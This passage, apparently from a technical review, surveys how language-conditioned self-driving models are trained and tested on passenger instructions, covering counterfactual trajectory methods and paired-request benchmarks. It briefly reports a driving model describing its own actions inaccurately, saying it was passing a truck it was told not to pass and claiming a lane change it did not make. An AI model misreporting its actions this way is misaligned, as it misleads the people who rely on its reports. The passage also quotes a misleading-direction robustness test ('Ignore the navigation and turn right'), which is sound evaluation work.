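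On 28 drives, a passenger gave directions while Google Maps ran silently and logged its own. The two sets of directions had 87 manoeuvres in common, so the researchers could compare the wording directly.

| Share of instructions that include | Passenger | Google Maps |
|---|---|---|
| A road name | 1.1% | 93.1% |
| A distance | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| A fixed object, such as a stop sign | 52.9% | 67.8% |
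| "Here" or "now" | 43.7% | 1.1% |
| "Continue" or "follow the road" | 36.8% | 1.1% |

Passengers and the app gave directions at similar times, with the first typically coming 22.8 seconds before the end of the manoeuvre from passengers and 24.7 seconds before it from the app. But the wording requires different skills. To follow "in 200 metres, turn right onto Main Street", a car has to judge distance or know the street's name. "Right here" requires it to know exactly when the passenger spoke, which it can't learn from a label written afterwards.

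The researchers then fine-tuned four open driving models on 54 drives with Google Maps directions and tested them on the passenger drives. The ADE over three seconds fell by 23 to 59 per cent, depending on the model. They also ran the fine-tuned models on the same moments with the passenger's instruction deleted.

| Fine-tuned model | ADE with instruction | ADE without |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.775 m | 0.772 m |
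| Alpamayo 2 Super | 0.693 m | 0.686 m |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.609 m | 0.661 m |
| Impromptu VLA | 0.554 m | 0.579 m |

Alpamayo 1.5 had an error of 1.887 metres before fine-tuning, so nearly all of its improvement remained without an instruction. It had probably learned how cars move in this city and how that movement looks through this camera. The instruction reduced the errors of Qwen-Drive and Impromptu VLA by a few centimetres.

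### Asking for the other turn

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer tested whether the models would follow an instruction that differed from what the driver did. They needed junctions where they knew which turns were legal, so they recorded drives on which software picked a legal manoeuvre at random at each junction. The drives included 321 encounters at 117 junctions. They then froze the camera images and the car's recent motion at 15 metres and 5 metres before the stop line, and asked each model for the legal manoeuvres that the driver had not made.

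The table shows how often the predicted path matched the requested manoeuvre. The figures in brackets are the percentage-point gain over the same model without an instruction, whose predictions sometimes match the request by chance.

| Model | 15 m before the line | 5 m before the line |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 32% (+8) | 10% (+2) |
| Alpamayo 2 Super, fine-tuned | 55% (+31) | 25% (+18) |
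| Qwen-Drive, sentence only | 43% (+19) | 34% (+21) |
| Qwen-Drive, sentence only, fine-tuned | 42% (+17) | 35% (+22) |
| Qwen-Drive, sentence and navigation command | 78% (+54) | 89% (+77) |
| Impromptu VLA, fine-tuned | 29% (0) | 14% (−1) |

Qwen-Drive planned the alternative manoeuvre in 78 and 89 per cent of cases when given a navigation command from its fixed list, but in only 43 and 34 per cent when given the sentence alone. Its main weakness is therefore in reliably linking a passenger's words to a manoeuvre it can already perform. Fine-tuning on app directions cut its ADE by 23 per cent but did not improve that link.

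ADE was a poor guide to whether a model followed instructions. Impromptu VLA, which had no instruction input before fine-tuning, predicted the recorded path slightly better with the instruction, but became no better at making a different turn on request. In Alpamayo 2 Super, deleting the instruction barely changed the ADE, yet fine-tuning made the model much more responsive to alternative requests. It was still unreliable close to the junction, making the requested manoeuvre in 4 per cent of cases at the stop line. This rose to 34 per cent when the researchers repeated the last camera frame and reset the motion history so that the car appeared to be parked. The approach to a turn apparently indicates what the driver is about to do, and this can affect the model's prediction more than the instruction does. The parked version changes both the images and the motion, so it can't show which matters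 more.

All of the passenger speech comes from one person in one city, and another passenger might use more street names. The models also had only a front camera, although Alpamayo 2 Super normally uses several. Most importantly, the study doesn't yet show that instructions spoken beforehand are better for training than labels written afterward. Four people have written such labels for the same videos, but the comparison is pending. It would require training identical models on identical videos with only the source of the language changed, and including a version with no instructions.

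Instructions spoken beforehand solve the timing and hindsight problems, but each one is still paired with a single action. Random routes help more with this because the view of the junction no longer predicts the instruction, at least until the car starts to position itself for the turn. The researchers used those drives for testing, but the same method could produce training data from real roads. Collecting it would be slow, and the method suits turns better than requests like "stay behind the truck", since no one can arrange the same encounter with a truck twice.

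### Simulating the actions nobody took

A simulator gets round the problem because developers can save a moment and work out what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SimLingo*, call their version Action Dreaming. They start with a recorded moment in the CARLA simulator, including the positions and speeds of surrounding traffic, and then generate other trajectories for the ego vehicle:

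- For "faster", they keep the path and press the accelerator more than halfway. For "slower", they brake.
- For a target speed, they pick a value between 0 and 35 metres per second and let a controller aim for it.
- For a lane change, they shift the path into another lane, a parking lane or even onto the pavement, with a random starting point and length.
- For an object, such as a traffic cone or another car, they bend the path towards it and choose a speed that reaches it in time.

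A simple model of steering and speed, which treats the car as a bicycle, turns these inputs into a trajectory. Other road users repeat their recorded movements and don't react to the car. The software checks each trajectory for collisions and marks it as safe or unsafe.

Some of the instructions are unsafe, such as driving into another vehicle. They are useful for training because a model that swerves towards a parked car when told to must be using the words. When a switch in the prompt is on, the model has to predict the requested trajectory, however dangerous, but nothing carries it out. When the switch is off, the model has to reject unsafe instructions. Half of the training samples come from these alternatives, and half from the original driving.

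Renz and colleagues tested the model in a simulated town that it had not trained on. A version trained only on CARLA's own navigation instructions followed 56 per cent of requests to go faster but only 3 per cent of requests to change lanes. The first figure probably overstates how well it followed instructions, since cars often speed up anyway. With Action Dreaming, the average success rate over all types of request rose to 72.96 per cent, from 28.22 per cent according to the paper's text or 24.52 per cent if the figures in its table are averaged. The extra training did not harm ordinary driving. On Bench2Drive, the driving score was 85.1 with it and 84.4 without, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

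The success rate measures predicted trajectories, which the car never drove, and everything took place in simulation. Replayed traffic is a tolerable assumption over a couple of seconds, but over longer periods it would not show the driver behind braking when the car pulls out.

In the later *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) measured how much of the benefit comes from the alternatives themselves. Their model first states one of four decisions about its speed (stop, slow down, keep going or accelerate) and then plans a trajectory. For each decision the driver didn't make, they created an alternative trajectory by changing the timing along the driver's path. They discarded trajectories that hit recorded traffic and used traffic rules to exclude other options, such as accelerating towards a red light. When they trained the model without these alternatives, the share of moments at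 which the trajectory contradicted the stated decision rose from 2 to 25 per cent, but the distance from the recorded path after three seconds barely changed, from 1.19 to 1.20 metres. A developer who measured only that distance would therefore have missed the rise in contradictions.

In this experiment, the model makes the decisions itself, and they concern only speed. Its planner accepts decisions from hand-written rules without retraining, so a passenger's "slow down" could presumably be given to it the same way, although Zhang and colleagues did not try this. Despite the agreement between decision and plan, the car's actual motion differed from the stated decision about half the time as it kept replanning.

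In discussing their benchmark, You and colleagues also recommend training on several feasible behaviours for each scene. They caution, however, that a model that carries out only one of two requests may still have understood both.

### Building alternatives from real recordings

A real street can't be rerun from a saved moment, so *Cartender* constructs alternative trajectories on top of real recordings. The recordings come from *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo dataset selected for unusual situations, such as roadworks, animals on the road and cars cutting in. It has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds, filmed by eight cameras. Its only routing input is the usual choice of left, right or straight, which Xu and colleagues derived from where the car went over the next ten seconds.

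The method, called Counterfactual Branching, treats the recorded path as one branch of several:

1. At a selected moment, a vision-language model proposes other things the car could do and an instruction for each. It describes each manoeuvre with a few parameters relative to the route.
2. Ordinary software turns the parameters into a trajectory, makes it start at the car's true position and speed, and smooths it.
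3. Rules reject trajectories that conflict with their instruction, start in the wrong state or demand impossible or uncomfortable movements.

This produced 3,603 feasible instructions for 2,487 scenes. Each instruction had four proposed trajectories, and 8,974 of the 14,412 proposals passed the rules. The first two proposals for each instruction became training examples if they passed.

Instructions that the scene does not allow take much less work to produce, because they need only a label marking them as infeasible, not a trajectory. The labels have errors, however. Two reviewers checked 228 of them and confirmed 202, or 88.6 per cent. Some of the remaining 26 may be requests that the car could have carried out, and training on those teaches the model to ignore reasonable requests.

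The designers judged the quality of the new trajectories with the dataset's Rater Feedback Score. For each scene in part of the dataset, experts rated three possible trajectories from 0 to 10, and a new trajectory scores well if it is close to one they rated highly. The accepted alternatives averaged 8.20, the recorded drivers averaged 7.91, and 67 per cent of the alternatives beat the recorded path for the same scene. A constructed path can beat a human one because these are difficult moments and the driver's choice is not always the one experts prefer. But the score measures how close a path is to good driving, not whether it follows the instruction, so a smooth overtake could score well as a response to "stay behind the truck".

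### How much weight to give the instruction

Training on alternatives teaches a model to change its behaviour when the words change. Taken too far, this gives the third model from the truck example, which obeys even when it can't. *Cartender* deals with this through a number between 0 and 1 called the compatibility gate:

$$g(s,\ell)=c_\ell\,p_s(\hat k\mid s)$$

Here $\hat k$ is the manoeuvre that the instruction $\ell$ most likely requests, $c_\ell$ is the system's confidence in that reading, and $p_s(\hat k\mid s)$ is its estimate of the probability that the scene $s$ supports the manoeuvre. The system learns this estimate from the feasible and infeasible labels. Suppose a passenger says "turn right" halfway along a block. The system might be 95 per cent sure that this means a right turn but estimate only a 10 per cent chance that one is possible there, so the gate is about 0.1.

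The gate is used at two points. The first is trajectory generation, where it serves as the weight in classifier-free guidance. Because the gate cannot exceed 1, it can weaken an instruction's effect but not strengthen it. At a gate of 0.1, the car drives almost as it would without the instruction.

The second point is the choice among 24 candidate trajectories. The system first discards candidates with impossible or uncomfortable movements, then scores each remaining trajectory $\tau_i$:

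$$z_i=b(s,\tau_i)+g^2\tanh a(s,\ell,\tau_i)$$

The base score $b$ depends on the scene and the trajectory. Only the second term depends on the instruction, and because $\tanh$ stays between −1 and 1, the instruction can raise or lower a score by at most $g^2$. The gate $g$ averaged 0.77 for feasible instructions and 0.31 for infeasible ones, so the limits are about 0.59 and 0.10.

The base score is trained on how close a path is to the training trajectories. Closeness doesn't reliably show whether the car followed the instruction, because the car can stay near a correct path and still brake at the wrong moment. The last training stage therefore freezes everything except the instruction term and trains that term by reinforcement learning. The reward compares the trajectory with the instruction and gives most weight to the moments when the car's motion changes noticeably.

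### What the alternatives achieved

The main test used 200 pairs of opposing requests, where both requests in a pair were feasible in the same recorded scene. It measured paired success, which counts a pair only if the model carries out both requests. A second test used 96 pairs of requests that differed in how or when to do something, such as braking gently or hard.

| Training | Both manoeuvres | Both manners or timings | Rater Feedback Score |
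|---|---|---|---|
| No language | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.24 |
| Recorded actions only | 23.7% | 3.1% | 6.32 |
| Recorded and alternative actions | 39.5% | 9.0% | 7.04 |
| The same, with the gate | 45.8% | 12.9% | 6.95 |
| Full system | 57.0% | 35.1% | 7.10 |
| Full system without the gate | 41.7% | 0.0% | 7.00 |

The test needs pairs of opposed requests because a model can fulfil a single request while ignoring it. In a separate count of single requests, the model with no language fulfilled 20 per cent by driving as it always does, but it could never fulfil two opposed requests.

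With the same underlying network, paired success rose from 23.67 per cent for recorded actions alone to 57.00 per cent for the full system. Adding the alternative trajectories accounts for nearly half of that gain, and the gate and the reward account for the rest. Rater Feedback Scores also improved, which suggests that following instructions didn't make the driving less sensible. Still, the full system failed at least one request in 43 per cent of the pairs. It was weak on timing, and when one instruction was to slow down early and the other was to slow down late, it got the order right in only 35 per cent of 32 pairs. In about 2 per cent of cases, no candidate passed the movement checks and the system returned no trajectory, so a real car would need a fallback.

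The designers measured the trade-off by switching the gate off in the finished model and leaving everything else unchanged. The gate cut the share of infeasible requests carried out from 53.36 to 14.18 per cent, and these requests moved the path by 0.34 metres instead of 3.6. But it also cut the share of feasible requests carried out properly, from 61.6 to 43.8 per cent.

It is also doubtful how much of this comes from judging the scene. The designers averaged success on feasible requests with restraint on infeasible ones, which gave 54.1 per cent with no gate and 64.8 per cent with the learned one. A constant gate, which weakens every instruction equally regardless of the scene, reached 61.9 per cent. By this measure, most of the benefit came from weakening the passenger's instructions across the board. The learned gate does carry information, but it is a mediocre detector of infeasible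 requests. With a threshold of 0.5, it caught 74 per cent of them, and 23 per cent of the requests it flagged were feasible.

The most serious weakness is that *Cartender* does not check its training trajectories for collisions. Its rules cover consistency, physics and comfort, and the paper states that neither these rules nor the Rater Feedback Score certifies that a trajectory is free of collisions. Action Dreaming and Commit2Drive both check their alternatives for collisions against recorded traffic. Adding such a check to *Cartender* would be hard with its recordings. Xu and colleagues point out that computing collisions requires the positions and later movements of everything on the road, which is impractical for something like a flock of birds. A constructed path into the left lane could therefore be smooth, comfortable and consistent with "move left" while passing through a motorcyclist,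 and the model would learn it as a correct response.

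## Testing whether the car follows the request

Scores for safety, route completion and average displacement error (ADE) don't depend on what the passenger asked for. A car that overtakes a truck after its passenger said "stay behind the truck" can still get perfect scores for safety and route completion. If the recorded driver also overtook, the car's ADE will be low as well.

ADE may be a poor measure even of driving quality. *WAM-Flow* (2026), a motion-planning paper, cites a finding from the NAVSIM benchmark that distance from the recorded path has a negligible correlation with closed-loop performance. Safety scores are also flawed, because a car can improve them by driving less. When Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) gave one model vaguer instructions in *ICR-Drive*, its infraction score improved from 0.82 to 0.95, but the share of the route it completed fell from 60 to 32 per cent. Completing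 the route is evidence that the car followed an instruction only when the instruction determined the route, and a request to stay behind a truck usually doesn't.

A model's own account of its driving is no better as evidence of whether it followed the request. When You et al. told Alpamayo 1.5, "Do not overtake; remain behind the slow truck", it overtook the truck and wrote that it was completing a pass. In another run, it correctly stayed in its lane but wrote that it was changing lanes.

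### Five ways to change the instruction

The useful tests keep the scene fixed and change the words. Suppose the original instruction is "overtake the truck".

| Test | New instruction | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | None | The text affects the driving | Whether any other text would do the same |
| Shuffle | One from another scene | The content of the text matters | Whether the car does what it is told |
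| Reword | "Go past that lorry" | Phrasing doesn't matter | Whether the car uses the words at all |
| Reverse | "Stay behind the truck" | The driving shifts the right way | Whether the car completes either request |
| Require both | Each request in its own run | The car can do either | Whether it did so by chance |

The first two tests need only recorded drives, and they can expose a model that ignores language. The four models in *doPlan* failed the second test because an unrelated instruction left their error about the same. Passing is weaker evidence that a model uses language, since it may drive worse without text simply because it never trained on an empty prompt.

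The rewording test is hard to place in this order. A model that ignores its instructions drives the same way however a request is phrased, so the test is useful only for a model that already responds to words.

Reversing the instruction also shows how much the predicted path changes in response. You et al. used 441 pairs of opposed instructions for recorded Waymo scenes. The two reference paths for each pair were 3.96 metres apart on average, but the paths predicted by four models differed by only 0.18 to 0.36 metres. A larger difference would not have proved that the models followed the instructions, because both paths could still be wrong. The junction tests described earlier avoided this problem by checking whether the path matched the requested turn.

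All of these comparisons need a baseline, because a model may drive differently when it gets the same instruction twice. A difference between "left" and "right" means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of "left". You and colleagues therefore ran the normal instruction three times in each scene of a small supplementary experiment with SimLingo, alongside opposite, empty, neutral and shuffled versions.

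### Language2Drive's pairs

Language2Drive, which You and colleagues released in October 2026, requires both. Each of its pairs contains two requests that are feasible in the same scene but exclude each other, such as "Turn left at this intersection" and "Go straight through this intersection". The car drives the scene once for each request, starting from the same position with the same traffic, sensor history and simulator seed, so only the request differs. Only the scoring software has access to the target and the reference path, so the model can't infer the answer from a route or a turn command.

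The main test has 64 pairs in the CARLA simulator, 16 in each of four categories:

- Atomic actions are single manoeuvres, such as turning left or going straight.
- Persistent behaviours have to last for a stretch of road. One pair contrasts passing a slow truck with staying behind it.
- Scene-grounded requests name a place, such as parking space B204 or its neighbour B205.
- Long-horizon programs have several stages. One example is "First visit B208, then go to F206", paired with the reverse order.

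A run counts as a strict success only if the car completes the request and does not also satisfy the opposite request. The car must also make progress, meet a deadline, and avoid colliding, running a red light or leaving the road. In most cases, the result must hold for two seconds.

Let $s_{ir,0}$ and $s_{ir,1}$ be 1 if the car succeeds on the first and second request of pair $i$ in wording $r$, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ pairs and $R$ wordings, the strict instruction success rate (SISR) and the counterfactual paired success (CFPS) are

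$$\mathrm{SISR}=\frac{100}{NR}\sum_{i,r}\frac{s_{ir,0}+s_{ir,1}}{2},\qquad \mathrm{CFPS}=\frac{100}{NR}\sum_{i,r}s_{ir,0}\,s_{ir,1}$$

A car that always turns left, tested on pairs of "turn left" and "go straight" requests, scores 1 on the first request in each pair and 0 on the second. Its SISR is $(1+0)/2$, or 50 per cent, because half of its runs match the request even though it never uses the words. Its CFPS is $1\times0$, or zero.

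A car that ignores the instruction can still complete a pair by luck. If it chose left with probability $q$ in each run, independently, it would complete the pair with probability $q(1-q)$, which can reach 25 per cent. Using the same seed for both runs is meant to prevent this, but You and colleagues caution that the seed may not fix every source of randomness in a model. A high paired score would therefore still need a check with the instruction removed.

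### How the models did

Three wordings of each request give 384 runs and 192 pairs per model. Alpamayo 1.5 succeeded in 31 runs, an SISR of 8.07 per cent. Both runs succeeded in two of the 192 pairs, a CFPS of 1.04 per cent. The other 27 successful runs were each paired with a failed run.

The table also gives results under relaxed criteria. The last column shows the share of the route completed, reduced for slow driving, on a scale from 0 to 1. It comes from 24 separate routes without passenger instructions.

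| Model | Requests, strict (of 384) | Pairs, strict (of 192) | Requests, relaxed | Pairs, relaxed | Ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 47 | 0 | 29.2% | 18.2% | 0.27 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 31 | 2 | 42.2% | 30.7% | 0.30 |
| SimLingo | 30 | 2 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 0.77 |
| Qwen-Drive | 7 | 0 | 15.6% | 3.1% | 0.01 |
| OneVL | 2 | 0 | 25.0% | 3.6% | 0.05 |
| Impromptu VLA | 1 | 0 | 19.8% | 6.2% | 0.02 |

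Under the strict criteria, the six models had 118 successes in total, and 110 of these (93.2 per cent) lacked a successful counterpart. You and colleagues make this CARLA finding their headline result, but it mainly shows that the models rarely completed any request. It does not prove that each model favours one manoeuvre regardless of the request, because success rates this low would produce nearly the same figure by themselves. If each model's successes had fallen at random across its runs, the six would have completed about five pairs, compared with the four they did complete, and about 91 per cent of successes would have lacked a counterpart.

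The recorded Waymo scenes offer better evidence that models repeat a default behaviour whatever the request. The 241 pairs of requests in this test contrasted stopping with going, or driving slowly with driving at normal speed, and the software scored the predicted paths. The model DriveMA-2B satisfied 38.4 per cent of single requests. If those successes had been spread at random, it would have satisfied both requests in about 15 per cent of pairs, but it did so in only 1.2 per cent. Three other models satisfied 34 to 35 per cent of single requests and never satisfied both in a pair. These results are close to those of the car that always turns left.

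### Safe driving in reconstructed streets

You et al. also tested 30 pairs of requests in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings. Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions and never left the road in its 60 runs, for a safety score of 100 per cent. Its driving score, which measures progress along a reference path, was 97.17. It completed seven of the 60 requests, but never both requests in a pair. Eight models each attempted all 30 pairs, and only one of the 240 attempts succeeded. In that attempt, SimLingo drove at 3 to 7 kilometres an hour when asked to, and at 8 to 12 when asked for that speed.

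In one scene, the passenger asked Alpamayo 1.5 to keep its lane in one run and to move one lane to the left in another. It stayed in its lane and got a driving score of 100 both times. The score allows the car to be up to 5 metres from the reference path, which is more than the width of an ordinary lane, so a car in the wrong lane can still get full marks.

The passenger's words hardly changed how Alpamayo 1.5 drove. In the typical pair, its two runs were 0.15 metres apart on average, and in pairs about speed they typically differed by 0.21 kilometres an hour. SimLingo responded much more, with typical differences of 2.61 metres and 3.51 kilometres an hour, but it was less safe, with a score of 68 per cent.

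### Wordings, stages and unsafe requests

No model completed both halves of any CARLA pair in all three wordings. SimLingo completed 15 of the 128 requests in at least one wording, but failed nine of those in another. Alpamayo 1.5 completed 16 in at least one wording, but failed 12 of those in another. LMDrive was more consistent, completing 17 in at least one wording and 14 of those in all three, but it never completed both halves of a pair.

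SimLingo's inconsistent requests included a left turn. The car passed the strict test with "Turn left at this intersection" but failed with "Take the left turn at the junction" and "At this intersection, go left". The relaxed criterion counted all three as left turns, and the last two failed only on safety, so the model apparently interpreted the request correctly each time. Each wording had only one run, so the difference in results may have nothing to do with the wording.

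The category totals show where the three better models had their successes. Each figure is out of 96 runs.

| Category | LMDrive | Alpamayo 1.5 | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic actions | 13 | 3 | 13 |
| Persistent behaviours | 22 | 16 | 12 |
| Scene-grounded requests | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| Long-horizon programs | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The six models succeeded on long-horizon programs only when the request was to maintain some condition until an event, as in "stay behind the bus until the junction". They succeeded in seven of 72 such runs. They failed all 504 runs that involved ordered visits, conditional destinations or a return to a remembered place.

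These failures don't show that the models forgot the later stages. When Alpamayo 1.5 had to visit one parking space and return to another, it hit a fixed object after 16 seconds in one run and stayed blocked. It was stationary for about 95 per cent of both runs, so it never got far enough for its memory of the later stages to matter.

Six further cases tested requests that a car should not carry out literally. Two were requests to park in an occupied bay. The other four were to overtake immediately when it was unsafe, to follow less than a second behind another vehicle, to drive at 50 kilometres an hour or more despite a speed restriction, and to cut in unsafely. The car should refuse two of the six requests, use a safe fallback for two and carry out a limited version of the other two.

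LMDrive stayed safe in five of the six cases but responded correctly in only two, both refusals. Alpamayo 1.5 completed the prohibited act in two cases and stayed safe in one. SimLingo never completed the prohibited act, but it was not safe in any case. Across all six models, none of the 24 runs that called for a fallback or a limited version of the request succeeded. Six cases are too few to rank the models, and the test included no harmless requests, so a car that refused everything could appear cautious.

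### What the strict criteria count as failure

Relaxing the criteria raises SimLingo's paired success from 1.04 to 35.94 per cent, or from two pairs to 69. It also lowers the headline figure, the share of SimLingo's successes that lack a successful counterpart, from 87 to 26 per cent.

Some of the strict requirements have little to do with whether the car understood the passenger. To park in a named space, it must stay within 20 centimetres of the boundary and 15 degrees of the right heading, then stand still for three seconds. The relaxed version allows 45 degrees and doesn't require a stop. In one pair from the reconstructed streets, the car must drive at between 20.25 and 21.75 kilometres an hour in one case and between 22.25 and 23.75 in the other, over a stretch about 1.5 metres long. Few passengers would notice the difference. In 23 of the 30 reconstructed pairs, the car had only 5.3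 seconds to comply after the instruction.

But the relaxed figure is based on too loose a test, because the car doesn't have to avoid the opposite behaviour. If its speed passes through two requested ranges at different moments, the same drive could satisfy both requests. Some of SimLingo's 69 pairs may have been satisfied this way. Repeating the runs without instructions would show how many.

The tests on recorded drives don't measure safety or involve a controller, but the predicted path has to satisfy its own request and fail the opposite one. Paired success ranged from zero to 3.3 per cent over three datasets. SimLingo was not among the models tested, so its true rate could be higher, but the result suggests that excluding the opposite behaviour makes a large difference. Scores were also low when You and colleagues gave partial credit. They scored how fully each request was completed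 and kept the weaker score in each pair, and SimLingo averaged 11.9 out of 100 and Alpamayo 1.5 averaged 12.5.

SimLingo's success rate of about 73 per cent in its own Action Dreaming test is much higher, but that test scores single requests and only on the predicted path, so late braking and steering errors don't affect the score. It also uses the same types of request that SimLingo was trained on, whereas Language2Drive adds named parking spaces and programs with several stages.

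SimLingo's strict success rate was 7.8 per cent even on single requests in CARLA, so pairing explains only part of the gap. A passenger needs the car to finish the manoeuvre safely, so the strict score matters more to them. A developer who wants to know whether the model understood the sentence would learn more from the predicted path.

### Unfamiliar simulators and small samples

Most of the models needed adapters to run in CARLA, and this worked poorly. OneVL, which was trained on NAVSIM data, received a single front view in NAVSIM format. Qwen-Drive received three generic camera views, and its adapter called it once per simulated second. Separate software then tracked the path it planned. The final column of the main table shows that Qwen-Drive, OneVL and Impromptu VLA made almost no progress on ordinary routes without passenger instructions, so their zeros for paired success are weak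 evidence about whether they can follow language. Qwen-Drive did respond to sentences in the junction tests.

This excuse is weaker for Alpamayo in the reconstructed streets. NVIDIA made both the simulator and the models, and the cars drove safely, but Alpamayo still completed no pairs under the relaxed criteria. A driving program with access to the targets completed both halves of all 30 pairs under three seeds, so the requests were possible to fulfill. You et al. report the same for every CARLA pair, although their appendix lists live checks for only 47 targeted cases there.

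The samples are small, and each model had only one seed per test. Three wordings of one request are not three independent tests, and several reconstructed pairs share a scene. Even if the 30 pairs were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10 per cent. A model that completed two pairs may therefore be no better than one that completed none. But the results are enough to show that no model comes close to following requests reliably under these conditions.

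### Reworded and misleading directions

Hamid and colleagues tested the effect of wording alone, using routes from LangAuto, the test that came with LMDrive. They ran LMDrive and BEVDriver, a related model that first combines its sensor data into a bird's-eye view. For each route, they fixed the weather, traffic and simulator seed, then wrote eight variants of the directions in each of four families: reworded, vague, noisy and misleading. "Proceed ahead and make a left turn" became "Just up ahead, take a left" when reworded and "Make a turn up ahead" when vague. Noisy variants had typing errors or odd capitals. Misleading variants contradicted the route, as in "Ignore the navigation and turn right."

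The table gives driving scores.

| Directions | LMDrive, short routes | LMDrive, full set | BEVDriver, short routes | BEVDriver, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 35.6 | 70.2 | 48.9 |
| Reworded | 55.5 | 40.8 | 61.2 | 43.3 |
| Vague | 55.2 | 28.5 | 60.4 | 31.3 |
| Noisy | 56.0 | 45.1 | 69.7 | 42.8 |
| Misleading | 36.8 | 31.2 | 37.7 | 34.7 |

On short routes, rewording the directions lowered LMDrive's score by 15 points. On the full set, both rewording and typing errors raised the score, with typing errors raising it by more than 9 points. Typing errors are unlikely to make directions clearer, and the score on the full set fell by 5 points when GPT-4o, rather than fixed templates, produced the versions with typing errors, so the gain was evidently not a stable effect of misspelling. Hamid and colleagues attribute a similar gain from GPT-4o's rewordings to the difficulty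 of the full set, where LMDrive often fails anyway and a different phrasing occasionally helps. Running LMDrive several times on the original directions would show how much the scores vary by chance.

The vague variants test how the car handles missing information, not whether it responds consistently. "Make a turn up ahead" doesn't give a direction, so a wrong turn doesn't show that the car misunderstood the request. The car should have asked which way to turn, or used its route if it had one.

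The misleading variants work like a reversal test, except that the score still rewards the original route, so a car that obeys the new sentence loses points. Both models lost more than 30 points on short routes, which is strong evidence that the words affected the driving but weaker evidence that the cars obeyed them. Some runs followed the false instruction off the route, but a car that became confused and stopped would also lose points. With GPT-4o's misleading variants, LMDrive's infraction score hardly changed while its route completion fell by 30 points, and Hamid and colleagues conclude that it mostly failed to finish instead of carrying out the contradictory manoeuvre. Unlike a score for the route alone, Language2Drive can distinguish these cases, because it checks each run against the request the car received.

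### Abstract goals and imagined futures

Software can use the car's position to check whether the car followed "Turn left", but not whether it responded well to "I feel sick", because several different drives could be a good response. The Intention-Drive benchmark covers abstract goals of this second kind, and its measure of success has changed between versions.

The earlier measure, Intent Success Rate, required a path to be physically possible and free of collisions. A vision-language model then judged whether the path fulfilled the passenger's goal. A baseline model with 2 billion parameters had an ADE of 1.35 metres and a collision rate of 2.1 per cent, but an Intent Success Rate of only 35.6 per cent. Since collisions were rare, most failures were probably paths that looked like reasonable driving but missed the goal. However, the success rate would be higher if the judging model accepted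 plausible paths to the wrong place.

The newer measure, Imagined Future Alignment, uses a world model to generate a picture of what would happen next, then scores how well that imagined future fulfils the goal. This score is a different quantity from the Intent Success Rate, so results from the two versions aren't comparable.

A generated picture of the car's future can make some outcomes easier to judge. If the passenger wants to get out near a hospital entrance, a picture of the car beside the entrance is clearer than a list of coordinates. But the picture is evidence of where the car will go only if it depends on the planned path. *RoboTALES*, a paper on training robots with generated video, reports that imagined futures often drift from the task and do not reliably reflect the robot's actions. A generator that also receives the passenger's request could draw the entrance because the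 request mentions it, even if the planned path leads past the entrance.

Developers could test for this by withholding the request from the generator and giving it deliberately wrong paths. If the score stays high, it reflects the generated image rather than the quality of the path. Similarly, when a model like Vega, described earlier, generates a path and a matching image together, agreement between them shows that the model is consistent, but a real car following that path might not end up where the image shows it.

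Even a faithful image can't establish that the van behind would have braked, because the van's reaction is generated too. It also doesn't show how the braking felt, which is most of what a carsick passenger's request is about. Measuring acceleration and jerk in an actual run and asking the passenger would give better evidence of that.

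## Requests about later parts of the journey

A passenger on a motorway asks the car to stay in its lane until it passes the construction, then move over for the next exit. Most of the planners described so far plan only three to six seconds ahead, so for most of the journey the lane change is far beyond the end of the plan.

To follow such a request, the car needs some record of what has already happened, even if its planner receives the whole sentence at every step, as the planner in AD-H, by Zhang and colleagues, does. The road may look the same a kilometre before the roadworks as it does a kilometre after them, with no cones in view, but the car should stay in its lane before the roadworks and move over after them. A planner that has only the view and the sentence must treat both cases alike.

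### The stages of a request

*doPlan*, the paper that introduced a dataset of long passenger instructions in September 2026, suggests that each part of an instruction can be pending, active, completed or invalidated. It offers these stages as a way to frame the problem and doesn't include a system that tracks them. On the motorway, the stages would change as follows.

| Moment | Stay in the lane until the construction ends | Move over for the next exit |
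|---|---|---|
| The passenger finishes speaking | Active | Pending |
| The car passes the last cone | Completed | Active |
| The car settles in the exit lane | Completed | Completed |
| Or: the car passes the exit before finding a gap | Completed | Invalidated |

For a pending part, the system has to store the action and the event that will trigger it, and keep checking for that event. The construction may be out of sight when the passenger speaks, so it has to store a description and match it to something later. "The next exit" is also ambiguous. If there is an exit within the roadworks, the passenger presumably means the one after it.

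While part of a request is active, it has to shape the current plan. If a passenger says "stay in this lane until the construction ends", the system must store which lane that was, because "this lane" would otherwise refer to whatever lane the car is in. At each step, the system checks whether the car is still in the stored lane and whether the construction has ended. A 50-metre gap between two rows of cones isn't the end of the construction, so a sensible check would wait until the road has been clear for some distance.

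The system also has to remember which parts of a request are complete. Otherwise, a second set of roadworks a few kilometres later could trigger the first half of the request again, or the car could move over twice.

A later part of a request can become unworkable before the car reaches it. The roadworks might close the lane the car is supposed to stay in, or end only 300 metres before the exit. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car covers that distance in 11 seconds, which may not be enough time to cross two busy lanes. While the car waits to change lanes, the system therefore has to check whether the change is still possible.

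### Instructions for longer drives

doPlan collected such requests using recordings from nuPlan. Software picked windows of random length and position, and 19 licensed drivers watched them through eight camera views alongside a map and wrote instructions using the taxi test from doScenes. Of 6,549 submissions, 1,395 were blank because the annotator saw nothing worth saying, which left 5,154 instructions. The windows last from 30 to 508.8 seconds, with a median of 80.4, while every doScenes clip lasts 12 seconds. The windows cover 50.9 hours of driving, or 169.1 hours if overlapping windows are counted separately.

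Of the instructions, 84.1 per cent refer to something in the scene. Most of these mention only fixed things, such as a junction. Of all instructions, 12.2 per cent mention only moving things and 18.5 per cent mention both. A car would therefore often have to recognise an object or place before it could tell that a stage had begun or ended.

Instructions were longer for longer drives. In the shortest fifth of the windows, instructions averaged 9.8 words, and 28.8 per cent of them had several sentences or the word "then". In the longest fifth, they averaged 27.8 words, and 62.6 per cent had several sentences or "then".

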